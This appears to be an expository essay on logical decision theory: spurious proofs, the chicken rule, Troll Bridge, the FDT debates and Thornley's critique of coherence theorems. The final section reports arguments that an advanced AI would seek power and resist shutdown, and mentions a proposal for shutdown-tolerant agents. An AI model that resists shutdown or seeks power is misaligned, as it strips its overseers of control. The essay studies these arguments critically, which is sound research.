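Drescher thought that different decision theories amount to different choices of which facts to keep and which to set aside. If the agent keeps the laws of physics and all facts about the past and present except the state of its own decision-making, it follows causal decision theory. If nobody specifies which facts it keeps, the result is evidential decision theory. If it also keeps facts about the future, it follows what he called "Fatalist Decision Theory", under which choosing is futile.

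This example shows that the trouble comes from the agent using a fact about its own choice to work out the value of an action it won't take. But the example is easy to dismiss, because the agent starts with the premise that it maximizes utility. One can refuse to grant that premise, as the critic of the three-axiom version of Newcomb's problem did with axiom 3. The agent facing the two bills has no such premise. It knows only its code, and its reasoning never reaches a contradiction.

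In 2010, a commenter under *What a reduction of “could” could look like* described having considered replacing the proof search with a function that assigns a probability to every logical statement, so that the agent could maximize expected utility. This would require a way to tell good functions from bad ones, and one idea was to penalize a function for any probability it assigns to false statements.

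The commenter realized that this isn't enough, and gave the example of the agent that gets 5 instead of 1,000 even though both its beliefs are true. An "evil" function can assign 99% probability to each of those beliefs and still score very well. The agent won't discover the problem through experience either, because it never tries the better action.

The reply was that a source of mathematical beliefs can be "100% truthful and evil at the same time", because a true statement need not be provable. Letting the agent use only statements it has proved would not keep out every misleading one, because the spurious proof about the $10 shows that a misleading statement can be provable too.

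### A malicious proof searcher

According to *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Benja Fallenstein was the first to point out that spurious proofs are a problem for updateless decision theory. Vladimir Nesov and another contributor, orthonormal, asked for a formal version of that intuition. They had good reason to ask, because the proof searchers in earlier posts were designed to behave well, and saying that a bad proof would mislead an agent does not show that the proof exists.

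The post describes an agent that receives a proof from someone else and checks it. Action 1 pays 5, and any other action pays 10. If the proof is valid and shows that some action pays u while every other action pays at most u, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it works out the problem itself.

The first attempt to write this down failed. The agent's input was a proof P, and P had to be about what the agent does when given P. P would therefore have had to contain itself, which no proof is long enough to do. Introducing a program Q that produces the proof solved the problem, because the proof then only has to mention Q, which can be short.

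Let X be the statement "when the agent is given Q's output, it gets 5 if it takes action 1, and at most 5 if it does anything else". Q goes through all possible proofs until it finds a proof of X, then returns that proof.

1. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds a proof and passes it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, which is valid, and takes action 1.
3. It gets 5, so the first half of X is true. The second half is true because the agent does nothing else.
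4. So if X is provable, X is true, and the formal system can prove this from the programs' code.
5. By Löb's theorem, X is provable.

Q therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes 5 when it could have had 10. The proof contains no errors, so checking it more strictly would not help. Whoever writes Q can get the agent to take the worse action without telling it anything false.

It can also happen without malice. Suppose the universe program runs a long calculation before returning 10. The natural proof that action 2 is better becomes longer, but the proof of X can ignore that branch and stays about the same length. A designer who sensibly decides to look first at actions with short proofs may then get the spurious one. In a variant from the post, the long branch returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is now the right choice, but the agent may still choose it because of the spurious proof, so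 checking whether the agent chose well would not reveal that its reason was bad.

### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev had published a repair three months before this example appeared. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives both the universe and the agent access to a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any program ever stops. To find out whether S proves a statement, the agent asks the oracle about a program that searches for a proof and stops when it finds one. The agent then works in three steps.

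1. If S proves that the agent does not take some action a, it takes a at once.
2. Otherwise, for every action a, it finds a number u such that S proves "A() = a → U() = u". If there is no such number for some action, it gives up.
3. It takes the action with the highest number.

Step 1 is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Slepnev credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. According to a comment under the post, an explicit form of the rule, "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity", dates to April 2011.

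If S is sound, the agent never has to apply this perverse-looking rule. Suppose S proves that the agent does not take a. The agent would then take a, or another action that S has also ruled out, so S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore cannot prove of any action that the agent will not take it.

Suppose S proves two different payoffs for the same action, "A() = a → U() = u" and "A() = a → U() = v". Since U() cannot return two numbers, S also proves that the agent does not take a. We have just seen that a sound S never proves this, so it proves at most one payoff for each action. In Newcomb's problem, S can prove from the text of U() that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000. These are the only payoffs it can prove, so the agent takes one box.

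The same argument resolves the problem of the $5 and $10 bills. S proves "A() = 10 → U() = 10" from the text of U(). If S also proved "A() = 10 → U() = 0", together they would prove that the agent does not take the $10, which a sound S cannot prove. The spurious conditional is still true if the agent takes the $5, but S has no proof of it.

S must be sound, not just consistent, to rule out wrong choices like the following. Let S be Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent", which is consistent but unsound, and let the agent check action 1 before action 2 in Newcomb's problem. S wrongly proves that it proves everything, including that the agent does not take action 1. By the chicken rule, S then proves that the agent takes action 1 and so does not take action 2. Because S is consistent, it has no proof that the agent does not take action 1. The agent therefore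 moves on to action 2, finds the proof that it does not take that action, and so follows the chicken rule and takes both boxes for $1,000.

The result needs strong assumptions. The agent needs a halting oracle, which nobody can build. S must be sound, which the agent can't prove. Every action must also have a provable payoff, and this fails in many games between players with different programs or different interests. A reader suggested assigning a payoff of 0 to any action without a provable one. Slepnev replied that this would work as a program, but he was uncomfortable calling the agent optimal in such a universe. The model does remove the arbitrary limit on proof length, and the agent does well in an exact sense, since if S proves that some action is best, the agent takes it.

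A commenter was at first excited that the rule yields a consistent theory of the consequences of every action, but then found the construction less interesting. Replacing every occurrence of the agent in the world with an equivalent program that S can't analyse would have much the same effect. But anyone who can find all those occurrences has already done the difficult part of working out how the world depends on the agent.

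*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* describes an agent that pictures the number it is about to select just before selecting it and at no other time, so someone with scans of its brain can show that it will select 5. If the agent may use those scans as premises, it can prove that it won't select 10, and the chicken rule then makes it select 10 solely to falsify the prediction. The rule was safe in Slepnev's model because no such proof exists in S if S is sound.

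### Troll Bridge

The chicken rule ensures that every action is consistent with what S proves, but a consistent account of an action can still be absurd. Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019), whose results he credits mostly to Sam Eisenstat, gives an example. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic. Crossing safely is worth 10, an explosion is worth −10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0.

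In the purely logical version, the bridge explodes if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent. The agent in the post compares all provable payoffs, but a simpler agent is enough to show the problem. It crosses if PA proves that crossing yields 10, and otherwise it wades. Let C be "the agent crosses", and let T be "C → U = −10". PA can carry out the following argument.

1. Suppose PA proves T, and suppose also that the agent crosses.
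2. By its code, the agent crosses only if PA proves "C → U = 10".
3. PA can check that proof and the agent's code, so it also proves C.
4. PA therefore proves both U = 10 and U = −10, which makes it inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and U = −10.
6. Lines 1 to 5 show that if PA proves T, then T is true.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves T.

Demski's version goes straight from the two payoffs to an inconsistency. Line 3 supplies the missing step, because two conditionals with the same premise and incompatible conclusions imply only that the premise is false.

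If PA is consistent, it can't also prove that crossing yields 10, so the agent wades through the stream, certain that the bridge would have exploded. But the troll never blows up the bridge as long as PA is consistent.

This agent has a built-in chicken rule. If PA proved that the agent does not cross, PA would also prove "C → U = 10", since a false premise implies anything, and the agent would cross. So PA doesn't rule out crossing, but crossing is consistent with PA only together with the false statement that PA is inconsistent. T therefore does not come from a refutation of its own premise.

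### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

A reader restated the agent's reasoning in a way that sounds sensible. If I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea. That means I have proved that my logic is consistent, which is possible only if my logic is inconsistent, so the bridge will blow up and I shouldn't cross. Demski accepted the paraphrase and agreed that the reasoning isn't obviously pathological, though he didn't think it was obviously sane either.

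He had no objection to the decision of an agent that acts only on proofs, because the bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and the agent cannot prove that. He objected to the agent's certainty about the explosion. It should be unsure what would happen, but it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

Demski compared this with evaluating a chess move. You have to work out what a move leads to before calling it insane. If you start by assuming that you would have to be insane to play it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, you may reject a good move only because you never make it.

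An observer who knows the agent's code and sees it step onto the bridge should conclude that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion. The agent's defence is that it draws the same correct conclusion about itself. But the agent is still deciding whether to cross, whereas the observer is using the crossing as evidence. Demski therefore sees Troll Bridge as a version of the dispute over evidential decision theory, like Yudkowsky's example of chewing gum and throat abscesses. An inconsistent logic would cause both the crossing and the explosion, and the agent refuses to cross because crossing would be a symptom of the inconsistency.

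The case against the agent is stronger once it can weigh risks. In Demski's second version, the agent assigns probability 1 to what it can prove and 0 to what it can refute. It crosses if it gives crossing a probability of 0, and stays if it gives staying a probability of 0. Otherwise it maximizes expected utility, and stays if there is a tie. The first of these rules is another chicken rule, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of it.

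Suppose the agent can prove that crossing yields −10, and suppose it crosses. Its expected utility is −10 for crossing and 0 for staying, so it can't have crossed to maximize expected utility. It must have crossed because it gave crossing a probability of 0, so the bridge explodes. Again, a proof that crossing is bad would make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing is bad.

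The argument doesn't depend on the size of the loss. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. With a gain of 10 for a safe crossing, refusing would make sense only if the chance of an explosion were above about 99.99999%. The agent has no independent grounds for such a figure. Its certainty comes from a proof that works only because the agent would accept it. In this case, refusing is hard to defend as caution and seems to be a mistake.

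Probabilistic reasoning doesn't help on the troll's bridge, because the agent gives probability 1 to anything it has proved. It does help with the related problem of trusting a successor. Stuart Armstrong noted that the Löbian obstacle to such trust does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, as Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) recall in *Understanding Trust*.

One commenter objected that the original proof depends heavily on what the agent does by default when it finds no useful proof. Demski replied that this dependence is itself worrying, and that one can adjust the troll to match a different default. He also argued that the agent doesn't need to know every logical consequence of its beliefs, as long as it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. He didn't write out that version. If the agent's proof search is limited, the argument would need a theorem like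 Critch's that accounts for proof lengths.

Experience may not protect the agent either. According to *Troll Bridge*, an agent that uses logical induction and sometimes explores at random could cross safely for a long time, earning 10 per crossing, and then stop crossing when it finds the proof. Demski omits the derivation of this claim too.

An agent that learns only by trial and error can also fail to cross if the troll punishes it for exploring. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski considers this a different problem because such an agent will cross if it starts out confident enough that crossing is good. The logical agent refuses to cross whatever its initial confidence, even though it could cross safely.

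### Valid proofs and good reasons

A valid proof in a sound system guarantees that its conclusion is true. But the agent needs to know what taking the $10 would lead to, and the material conditional "if I take the $10, I get nothing" does not express this. The proof of "A() = 10 → U() = 10" traces what U() does with a 10, so it is about the consequences of taking the $10. The spurious proof shows that the agent returns 5, which makes the conditional true whatever taking the $10 would lead to.

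The post *a possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* turns this into a rule that the agent should not infer the utility of a hypothetical action from having made the decision. The rule correctly rejects the spurious proof, but it is difficult to apply when the world contains a predictor, because the agent then needs to infer from its decision what the predictor expected. If the rule excludes that inference too, the agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

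Another proposal is to remove the bias in the search by having the agent act on a proof that either action is superior, instead of waiting for a proof in favour of the $5. A commenter on *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* agrees that this would make the agent more robust. In a simple universe, the agent would probably find the right proof first. The commenter warns that this isn't guaranteed, and that a spurious proof is more likely to come first in a more complicated universe.

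No real agent can be sure that its hardware will do what its code specifies, and many people suggest that this uncertainty would solve the problem. *Embedded Agency* gives two objections. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the choice between the bills can still reason spuriously about that case. Second, uncertainty gives every action some probability, but it doesn't make the agent's expectations about each action reasonable. For example, suppose an agent almost always takes the left-hand path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would then be insane, and it may go left for that reason alone, without having learned anything about the path on the right.

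A commenter under Slepnev's halting-oracle post proposed a more careful use of randomness. The proof would assume that each agent has a small chance of being a different program that acts at random. In Newcomb's problem, this works if a random program always replaces both the agent's own run and the predictor's run of it, because the prediction still matches the act and taking one box looks better. But suppose the replacements are independent and the agent normally takes both boxes. When a replacement makes it take one box, the predictor has most likely run the normal program and left the opaque box empty, so taking one box looks worthless. Slepnev accepted that the first version solves Newcomb's problem but thought its assumption too strong, and he doubted that the second would work.

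An agent can also occasionally take each action at random, which is called epsilon-exploration. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes it as the counterpart of the chicken rule for agents that use logical induction. Such an agent gets its probabilities from a kind of market in which simple strategies, called traders, bet on statements. A trader can bet that some action would turn out badly. If the bet stops the agent from taking the action, the trader loses no money and can make the same bet in the next round. Exploration makes the agent take the action occasionally, so it has some data on the results.

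Data from random experiments come from actions that nobody could predict. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare random experiment, the interviewer may not foresee the theft or may not think it worth punishing, so stealing looks profitable. But an agent whose normal policy was to steal wouldn't get the job.

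Demski concludes from Troll Bridge that agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, even though the rule exposes them to the troll. Giving up the rule would be worse, because spurious proofs are much more common than trolls. A longer list of exceptions is unlikely to help either. Eisenstat's original example targeted a proposal to judge counterfactuals by proof length. That proposal essentially generalizes the chicken rule and fails in the same way.

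In 2021, Demski thought the best place to block the argument was the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "the agent does not cross". Letting the agent take its own proofs less seriously would block that step, but he considered this unprincipled because an agent generally reasons better the more closely it respects logic, and this would be an exception for a single problem.

He preferred to let the agent keep two separate estimates for each action. One is its ordinary conditional expectation, which must agree with anything the agent has proved. The other is a counterfactual expectation, which guides the choice and can differ from the first. Suppose both estimates for crossing are 10. If the agent proved that crossing yields −10, the first estimate would fall to −10, but the second could stay at 10. The agent would then cross for a good reason, and the bridge would hold.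 A proof of disaster would therefore no longer bring about the disaster, so Löb's theorem does not apply, the proof never appears, and both estimates stay at 10.

Demski argued that the two estimates have to agree in practice, because an agent whose estimates differ will accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. He considered the objection that the troll could blow up the bridge whenever the estimates differed. In his view, that troll would be punishing everyone who doesn't follow evidential decision theory, and then obviously nobody should cross. The harder problem was finding rules that make the two estimates agree in real situations without forcing them to agree in hypothetical ones. Demski had not found such rules, and he described the post as a "brain-dump".

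## What does a formal model leave to informal judgement?

A proof can show that an agent loses to a troll that punishes anyone who has the wrong decision theory, but people still have to argue about whether the loss is the agent's fault. A theorem about an agent program and a world program applies to a decision only if the programs model that decision accurately, and the argument that they do is informal.

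### Turning a story into a program

The philosopher William MacAskill described a case called Bomb in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in Left if the simulation took Right, and put nothing in Left if the simulation took Left. Her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she wrote that she had predicted you would take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left. You are the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict your actions again.

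A commenter noticed that the story doesn't settle what the simulation sees when it looks into Left. Anyone who writes the story as a program has to decide:

```
def world_1():
    bomb = agent("Left is empty") == "Right"
    seen = "bomb in Left" if bomb else "Left is empty"
    return payoff(agent(seen), bomb)

def world_2():
    bomb = agent("bomb in Left") == "Right"
    seen = "bomb in Left" if bomb else "Left is empty"
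    return payoff(agent(seen), bomb)
```

Both programs leave out the predictor's rare errors, which would flip the value of `bomb`. The following comparison of two ways of choosing includes those errors.

| The agent takes | Result in world_1 | Result in world_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left if it is empty, Right if it holds a bomb | Pays nothing, or $100 if the predictor errs | Pays $100, or nothing if the predictor errs |
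| Left in either case | Pays nothing, or burns if the predictor errs | Pays nothing, or burns if the predictor errs |

In world_1, the prediction depends only on what the agent does when Left is empty, so an agent loses nothing by avoiding a bomb it can see. In world_2, the prediction depends on what the agent does when it sees a bomb. An agent that takes Left even then will almost never find a bomb there. Averaged over all runs, it does better than an agent that avoids the bomb, as long as burning to death is no worse than losing 10<sup>26</sup> dollars. The two programs differ in one argument of one function call, and both are compatible with MacAskill's wording. No theorem about either program can show which is the right model of Bomb, and that question belongs to what Slepnev called the verbal part of a decision theory.

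Replying to MacAskill, Demski proposed a rule for this step. Anyone who states a decision problem should also give a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it. He called this the problem's construction and would score agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes all the runs in which Left turns out to be empty.

The rule would have exposed the gap about the simulation, but it also favours one side of the dispute. MacAskill asks what to do once you can see the bomb. Someone who thinks that only the outcomes still open to you matter will take Right in both world_1 and world_2. Asking for a construction doesn't refute that view, because it replaces MacAskill's question with one about averages.

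### Fair problems

Researchers call a decision problem fair if the agent's code affects the payoff only through its outputs. If replacing the agent with another program that gives the same outputs on the same inputs can change the payoff, the problem is unfair. Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem and both versions of Bomb pass this test. A world that measures the agent's running time fails it.

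A theorem that some agent does as well as possible needs an assumption that rules out worlds where agents are punished merely for the decision theory they accept. In June 2026, a blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog published *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critique of functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to timeless decision theory (TDT). One argument in the LessWrong thread on the post was that a government might torture everyone who accepts FDT, so accepting it would make people worse off. A defender replied that this has nothing to do with FDT, because for any theory somebody can describe a world where the theory's followers are murdered and everyone else is rewarded.

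The assumption also excludes worlds that nobody designed to punish the agent. A FairBot with a limited proof search will defect against a program that cooperates with it if the shortest proof of that cooperation exceeds the limit. A program with the same outputs but a proof within the limit would get a better result, so a Prisoner's Dilemma against this FairBot is unfair. Much of what makes programs that read each other's code interesting falls outside the class of fair problems.

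People who favour fully specified toy models argue that writing everything out exposes hidden assumptions. If a step in a proof works only when the payoff doesn't depend on the agent's code, the author has to say so. If the author forgets, a reader can write a world program for which the theorem is false. When an argument relies on an undefined quantity, such as "the utility I expect given that my algorithm returns this", two readers can disagree about what the agent will do, and neither can prove their answer.

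The definition is harder to apply to people. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, claim that FDT does at least as well as its rivals whenever the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its actual and counterfactual behaviour in the dilemma. Wolfgang Schwarz, an academic philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, asked in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) what "depends" means. A causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the opaque box. If "depends" means evidential dependence, evidential decision theory will often do better. Schwarz could find no neutral reading on which FDT always wins.

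For programs, the swapping test gives the word a neutral meaning, and Newcomb's problem passes the test. A causal decision theorist can accept that result and still deny that success on such problems shows which choice is rational. The formal definition makes the claim about FDT easier to check, but someone still has to explain why this class of problems matters.

### Maximizing a number that is already fixed

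In 2012, a reader struggling with Slepnev's technical posts asked him what would count as a solution to one of his problems. Slepnev answered that a solution is an agent program, but that "return 1" wouldn't count even where 1 is the best action, because he wanted a single agent that would also succeed if somebody swapped the labels of the actions or added spaces to its source code. He admitted that nobody had a rigorous definition of what it means to maximize the output of a program without inputs. Researchers had only isolated cases, and he said he was barely less confused than the reader.

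For any pair of programs agent() and world(), a general definition would have to evaluate counterpossibles about what world() would return if agent() returned something else. Soares and Fallenstein attempted such a definition twice.

The first attempt, like TDT, intervenes on a node that stands for the agent's algorithm. Drawing the graph requires a way to recognize algorithms inside physical processes, which nobody has. Even with one, it would be unclear how far a change should spread. An opponent defined as "do what A() does 80% of the time" obviously changes when A() changes. It is much less clear whether the change should also affect an opponent that predicts A() from a rough model, or a program whose choices are correlated with the agent's although its code never refers to A(). We can often test causal arrows by intervening on one thing and observing another, but we can't alter a fact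 of arithmetic to see which others change with it.

In the second attempt, a search for proofs replaces the graph. Let E() be a program for the environment, which returns an outcome.

1. Take the best outcome o that you haven't yet considered.
2. For each action a, check whether Peano arithmetic proves "A() = a → E() = o". If it does for some action, return that action.
3. If it doesn't for any action, go back to step 1. If no outcomes remain, return a default action.

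Any proof of the implication already accounts for how the agent's output affects the result, so nobody has to locate the agent in the environment. Suppose the agent using this search plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The search finds no proof that either action yields 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, and returns "cooperate".

The procedure needs a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best action, and a definition doesn't have to be computable. The procedure also can't handle random outcomes, or actions whose results Peano arithmetic can't prove, which is a more serious limitation.

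It also gives wrong answers in cases with neither difficulty. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low lead to outcomes 3, 2 and 1, and let A() be a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic proves that A() doesn't return Med, so there is a spurious proof of "A() = Med → E() = 3". If the search tries Med before High, it will identify Med as the best action available to A().

This error can't occur when the agent is the proof search itself, because the search has a built-in chicken rule, like the agent at the troll's bridge. If Peano arithmetic ruled out some action, the search could only return a different action that also has a proof of the best outcome, and the agent would get that outcome. If Peano arithmetic rules out no action, the search finds only genuine implications.

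The definition therefore works for an agent that uses it to choose, but it fails as an account of what other programs could have achieved, which we need in order to say that a program chose badly. Soares and Fallenstein also could not see how to extend the definition to expected utility, because that would require probabilities conditional on A() = a, which has probability zero when the agent doesn't take a. They were not sure that a satisfactory general method exists.

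### Is functional decision theory specified?

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) write that an FDT agent should consider which output of its decision function would lead to the best outcome. The agent therefore has to evaluate counterpossibles. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't explain how, and listed this as an open problem.

Schwarz had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. When he published his objections, he separated his reasons for thinking the theory wrong from the reasons academic philosophers found the account hard to take up. On the second point, he worried that the paper contained so little about supposing the impossible.

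When mathematicians prove something by contradiction, they reason from a false supposition and accept whatever follows from it, however absurd. Schwarz applied this standard to a version of Newcomb's problem. He concluded that if FDT recommended taking both boxes, the second box would be empty, and would also contain a million dollars and a round square.

FDT therefore needs a more selective kind of supposition. But an agent that supposes its function returns something else is presumably still certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and some of those axioms together imply that the supposition is false. Being certain of both the axioms and the supposition makes the agent's probabilities incoherent. Yudkowsky and Soares claimed that an existing theorem supporting causal decision theory could be adapted to FDT, but that theorem assumes that probabilities stay coherent under supposition.

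Schwarz also asked what stays fixed when we imagine FDT giving different advice. Suppose it recommends B in one problem and B′ in another, and we imagine that it recommends A in the first. If its advice in the second problem may change too, an agent could choose an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different situation. He suggested avoiding impossible suppositions by supposing instead "I am the kind of agent who chooses A", which is possible because some possible agents do choose A. He assumed that Yudkowsky and Soares had a reason for rejecting this, but they hadn't given one.

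MacAskill raised a related objection about when two things run the same algorithm. In his example, a foreign calculator shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. The calculators compute different functions if the sign means the same in both countries, but if the foreign convention is reversed, they compute the same function and write the answer differently. The foreign calculator is physically identical in both cases. MacAskill concluded that no fact about a predictor's machinery determines whether it ran your algorithm, and therefore that nothing determines whether you should take one box under FDT.

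MacAskill also argued that most predictors in Newcomb's problem wouldn't run your algorithm under any interpretation. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. If functional decision theory (FDT) ignores that kind of correlation, its followers will take both boxes in most versions of the problem, which FDT was supposed to solve. If FDT takes the correlation into account, someone has to explain why it should. Until then, MacAskill considered FDT more a promise of a new decision theory than an actual one.

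Demski replied that the vagueness was partly deliberate. He understood FDT as an umbrella term for a family of theories, and pointed to UDT as a more concrete member. UDT has a clear standard of success, the highest expected utility according to the agent's initial beliefs. That standard is exact for a single player in a game with a fully described tree of moves, but he acknowledged that it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logical facts. He also argued that the indeterminacy affects other theories, since evidential decision theory has serious trouble with a program that can prove too much about its own actions.

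This answers the charge that the whole family of theories is empty, because anyone can calculate what UDT recommends in world_1 and world_2. It doesn't defend the parts that MacAskill and Schwarz attacked. Demski himself says the FDT paper concentrated on the difficult logical cases, for which his exact standard doesn't yet exist.

### Is its advice wrong?

A complete theory of counterpossibles would answer the complaint that FDT is underspecified. It would not satisfy people who find FDT's advice unacceptable, and might make their objections easier to state.

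MacAskill's objection relies on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which you should take the option that gives you most whenever you know exactly what each option will give you. In Bomb, you know that Left kills you and Right costs $100. He argues that FDT still tells you to take Left, because if your algorithm returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too and there would be no bomb. His account of what FDT recommends is mistaken on the world_1 reading but accurate on the world_2 reading, where it needs no theory of similar algorithms because the predictor simulated you.

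In one of Schwarz's examples, you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. Functional decision theory (FDT) recommends refusing, since people who refuse are less likely to be blackmailed. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer gain that advantage. In another example, you are deciding whether to have children, which would make you miserable. You have reason to think that your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, you probably wouldn't exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not at all. FDT therefore recommends having children. Schwarz concluded that people who follow FDT have much worse lives in this case than causal decision theorists.

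A commenter replied that most of these cases are impossible. If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, nobody who follows FDT receives the threat. The example about children requires an endless line of ancestors who all made the same choice. Schwarz answered that he had meant very reliable but fallible predictors, which would make all the cases possible. The commenter had already argued that, with such predictors, the situations in which FDT loses are less likely than those in which it wins.

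Their disagreement was therefore about what to measure. Schwarz accepted that purely selfish people who follow FDT will often do better on average across a population, partly because they rarely face blackmail. He preferred to compare how theories do in each decision problem, regardless of how the person came to face it, and by that measure causal decision theory usually does better. He conceded that he couldn't prove his measure was better. About blackmail, he wrote, "Neither of us can prove that their judgement is right from neutral premises."

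MacAskill tried to explain the disagreement with a distinction from moral philosophy between the standard for judging an act and the procedure for choosing one. The standard for winning at chess is checkmate, but a player who thought only about that would lose to one who followed good rules of thumb. He thought that causal and evidential decision theory offer standards for judging individual acts, while Yudkowsky and Soares were mostly asking which procedure an agent should run. A causal decision theorist can say that defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma is the right act but that it is better to be someone who cooperates. The best procedure also depends on the world the agent is in, since nobody should want to run functional decision theory where people burn its followers at the stake.

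That diagnosis explains a lot, but a follower of FDT can reject it by denying that the right act can differ from the one the best procedure would choose. According to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026), the two sides have reached an impasse and won't give up their intuitions. The paper proposes a way out, starting from the observation that LessWrong's decision theorists and academic ones are trying to do different things.

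### From a theorem to an English sentence

People can overstate in ordinary language what a theorem shows, even when the theorem is exact and nobody disputes its proof. One long dispute of this kind is about preferences. Many writers on AI safety have cited theorems to argue that an advanced AI system will choose as if it were maximizing expected utility, since any other agent harms itself by its own standards. They often add that such a system would tend to seek power and resist being shut down.

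In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) looked up the theorems these writers cite. The harm is pursuing a dominated strategy, one that is worse than some available alternative in a respect the agent cares about and better in none. The table compares three of the results with the popular version.

| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem | Preferences are complete, transitive, independent and continuous | The agent's choices maximize expected utility |
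| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive, and the agent avoids dominated strategies | The agent's choices maximize expected utility, for some set of probabilities |
| Dutch book argument | The agent avoids bets that together guarantee a loss | Its degrees of belief obey the rules of probability |
| Popular version | The agent avoids dominated strategies | The agent's choices maximize expected utility |

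The popular version of the coherence argument omits the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) summarizes the idea as a warning that if you don't maximize expected utility, "you will make strictly worse choices by your own lights", at least in some situations. In an essay that Thornley quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that if we can't see your behaviour as expected utility maximization, "you must be visibly shooting yourself in the foot".

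Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. An agent with incomplete preferences can still choose when it has to, but between some options it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, meaning that it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Suppose you can have either a Fabergé egg or your long-lost wedding album, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. For many people it wouldn't, so they have a gap, and nobody can represent them as maximizing expected utility.

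The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves the agent worse off. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of the other two.

1. The agent can keep A or give it up for a further choice. It doesn't prefer A to everything that follows, so it may give A up.
2. It can now take B or A−. It doesn't prefer B, so it may take A−.
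3. It has ended up with A− when it could have kept A.

The agent's preferences permit this at each step but don't require it. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down, which prevents the loss. After giving up A, the agent takes B.

He also shows that this policy never requires the agent to act against its preferences, if those preferences are transitive and the agent can foresee the trades. Suppose the policy ruled out B because B was worse than A, and the only other option, C, was worse than B. Then C would also be worse than A. The agent would have foreseen at the start that both later options were worse than A, so it would have kept A.

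Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied with a theorem. Suppose a function gives the amount an agent would pay to switch from any possible world to any other, and no cycle of switches makes the agent pay a positive total. If the agent would pay to go from one world to a second and from the second to a third, it must demand payment to go from the third back to the first. This follows in one line, because otherwise the three switches would form a forbidden cycle. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out circular preferences. Shah noted that it assumes completeness, because the function has a value for every pair of worlds. A proof's notation can thus contain an assumption that few readers will look for there.

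Shah and Thornley soon agreed that it is accurate to say an agent that has complete, transitive preferences and avoids dominated strategies must be representable as maximizing expected utility. They still disagreed about whether anyone had made an error. Shah held that no English summary can list every assumption, and that writers should state the ones their readers might reject. He thought the important one was that an AI system has goals at all. Thornley answered that including the missing assumption would have taken only a few more words.

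Oliver Habryka, another commenter, thought completeness was reasonable and asked for a realistic example of a powerful and useful system without it. Jan Kulveit replied that every real agent has limited computing power, so none has complete preferences. Habryka agreed, but said that no real agent updates its beliefs perfectly either. One critic in the LessWrong discussion compared Thornley's argument to pointing out that a rock never pursues a dominated strategy either, since it has no preferences.

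That comparison is unfair to an agent with a few gaps in its preferences, which can have firm preferences about most things and act on them competently. The objection works better against an agent with very few preferences, which avoids exploitation mainly by not caring. Thornley has the stronger case on the main point, because a designer might deliberately leave out the assumption. He has since used incomplete preferences in a proposal for agents that don't resist being shut down.

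The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, author of a book of money-pump arguments, objected to the policy itself. He argued that once the agent has given up A, A is no longer available and gives the agent no reason to avoid A−. Thornley replied that Gustafsson's arguments concern what rationality requires, whereas the claim about AI is a prediction. An advanced system might remember its past options and avoid a loss, even if an ideally rational agent would ignore them. It therefore takes an informal argument to get from the theorem to a claim about rationality, and a second to get from there to a claim about what engineers will build.

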